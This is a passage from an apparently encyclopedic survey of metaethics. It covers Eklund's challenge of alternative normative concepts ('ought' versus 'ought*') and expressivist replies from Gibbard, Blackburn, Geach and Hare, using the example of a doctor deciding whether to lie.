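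McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that fixing reference by role does nothing to secure ardent realism. The doctor's case illustrates why. If everyone's "ought" had to refer to what V_A favours, no community could use the word for what V_B favours. That would be a fact about which meanings are possible, and it's unclear why it would show that reality favours comfort over honesty. In his 2019 review of the book, Matt Bedke suggests that ardent realists should focus less on what normative concepts do and more on our experience of normativity as inherent, authoritative guidance. But members of the rival community may have the same experience when they think about what they ought* to do.

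Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected that if a community applies "right*" to everything we know to be wrong, it is no longer talking about rightness. Eklund (2019), in *Reply to Bykvist and Olson*, answers that it doesn't matter whether "right*" expresses a concept of rightness in the ordinary sense. The rival concept matters because people use it to guide their actions as we use ours. If something other than this action-guiding role, such as causal history, determines what each word refers to, we need to know why that difference should give our word more authority.

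In a master's thesis, *Understanding the Alternative Normative Concepts*, Spiller (2026) questions how Eklund tells normative concepts apart. According to Spiller, Eklund relies on an unstated "Fragility Assumption", which is false on some views of concepts that philosophers still take seriously. On those views, the supposed rivals aren't alternatives at all. Eklund would then have to defend the assumption before the realist needed to answer him. However, his problem about whole systems of concepts might remain, since it doesn't require each concept in another system to match one of ours.

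In *Quasi-naturalism and the problem of alternative normative concepts*, Camil Golub gives an expressivist reply, which he developed in a 2022 paper. He argues that if the other community's concepts don't compete with ours, we can ignore them. If they do, then what both communities' "ought" refers to is itself a moral question, which we can settle with moral arguments. We can argue that the patient's comfort matters more and conclude that the other community's claims are false. Eklund asks what would make our claims true and theirs false. If it is something about the world or about the role of "ought", realists who aren't expressivists can say that too. If it is only that our inquiry leads to our answer, the other community's inquiry may lead to theirs.

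Perhaps we should accept that there are many normative properties. Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, considers a world in which many such properties prescribe different actions. Seungsoo Lee argued in 2025 that such a pluriverse is inconsistent. It can be true without contradiction that the doctor ought to lie and ought* not to, just as a move can be legal in chess and illegal in draughts. But the players can choose a game, while both of these properties are supposed to determine what the doctor should do, all things considered. Anyone who thinks there is only one correct answer to what she should do must give up the pluriverse or deny that both properties determine it.

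### What the word is for

Once the doctor has learned what she ought to do and what she ought* to do, she still faces the question of what to do. Most philosophers have assumed that this question is about some special normative fact. Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, rejects this assumption, although he allows that there may be truths about what we ought to do. On the kind of view Eklund attributes to him, the doctor answers the question by deciding what to do, not by forming a belief.

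Expressivists apply this idea to moral words themselves. When Ana calls the lie right, she is supporting it, much as she might by voting for it. On this view, the word "right" is special because it helps a speaker settle on a course of action and persuade others to accept it. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard argued that discussing what makes sense to do helps people coordinate, because it leads them to accept similar norms. For example, if every doctor in a hospital followed a private rule about lying, they would soon need a word like this to agree on a shared rule.

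Expressivism explains why we translate moral words by what people do with them. Yudkowsky thinks a computer would be mistranslating if it rendered an alien species' word as "morality" when the word referred to eating babies. A reader pointed out that a defender of slavery could likewise have claimed that abolitionists who condemned slavery weren't disagreeing with him about morality, only talking about something else called "abolitionism". That claim would have been absurd. For an expressivist, the two sides disagreed because both used "wrong" to oppose things and to get others to oppose them. By the same reasoning, we should translate "p-right" as "right" and say that the Pebblesorters disagree with us.

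Expressivists also don't have to say that an act is right whenever someone approves of it. As Simon Blackburn and Mark Schroeder have argued, "an act is good if and only if I approve of it" is itself a moral claim, and an expressivist can reject it. Before she takes the murder pill, Ana can say that killing would be wrong even if she came to approve of it. She is expressing her present opposition to killing in that imagined situation, so she reaches the same verdict as someone whose "wrong" has a fixed referent.

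In a well-known objection from the 1960s, the British philosopher Peter Geach pointed out that people also use moral words without supporting or opposing anything. Ana can accept "if lying is wrong, then getting the nurse to lie is wrong" while thinking that lying is fine. Yet "wrong" must mean the same thing there as in "lying is wrong", or the two sentences together wouldn't imply that getting the nurse to lie is wrong. Gibbard answers that a conditional rules out certain combinations of plans and beliefs. Anyone who accepts Ana's sentence and opposes lying must also oppose getting the nurse to lie, or be inconsistent.

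Even if this works, the word's role doesn't give anything authority over people who decide differently. Hare tried to derive such authority from that role. He argued that moral judgements prescribe actions, apply equally to all similar cases and override other considerations, and that a form of consequentialism follows. Eklund objects that this would show only what follows for people who make judgements with those features. The Pebblesorters could ask why they should make moral judgements instead of moral* ones. It also doesn't help to say, as many expressivists do, that calling "the lie was right" true just repeats that the lie was right. Ana can then call her claim true and Ben's false, but Ben can do the reverse.

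A word can also have both a function and a referent. "Poison" refers to substances that harm the body, and people put it on bottles to warn others not to drink. Ana might likewise use "right" both to refer to what V_A favours and to tell the nurse what to do.
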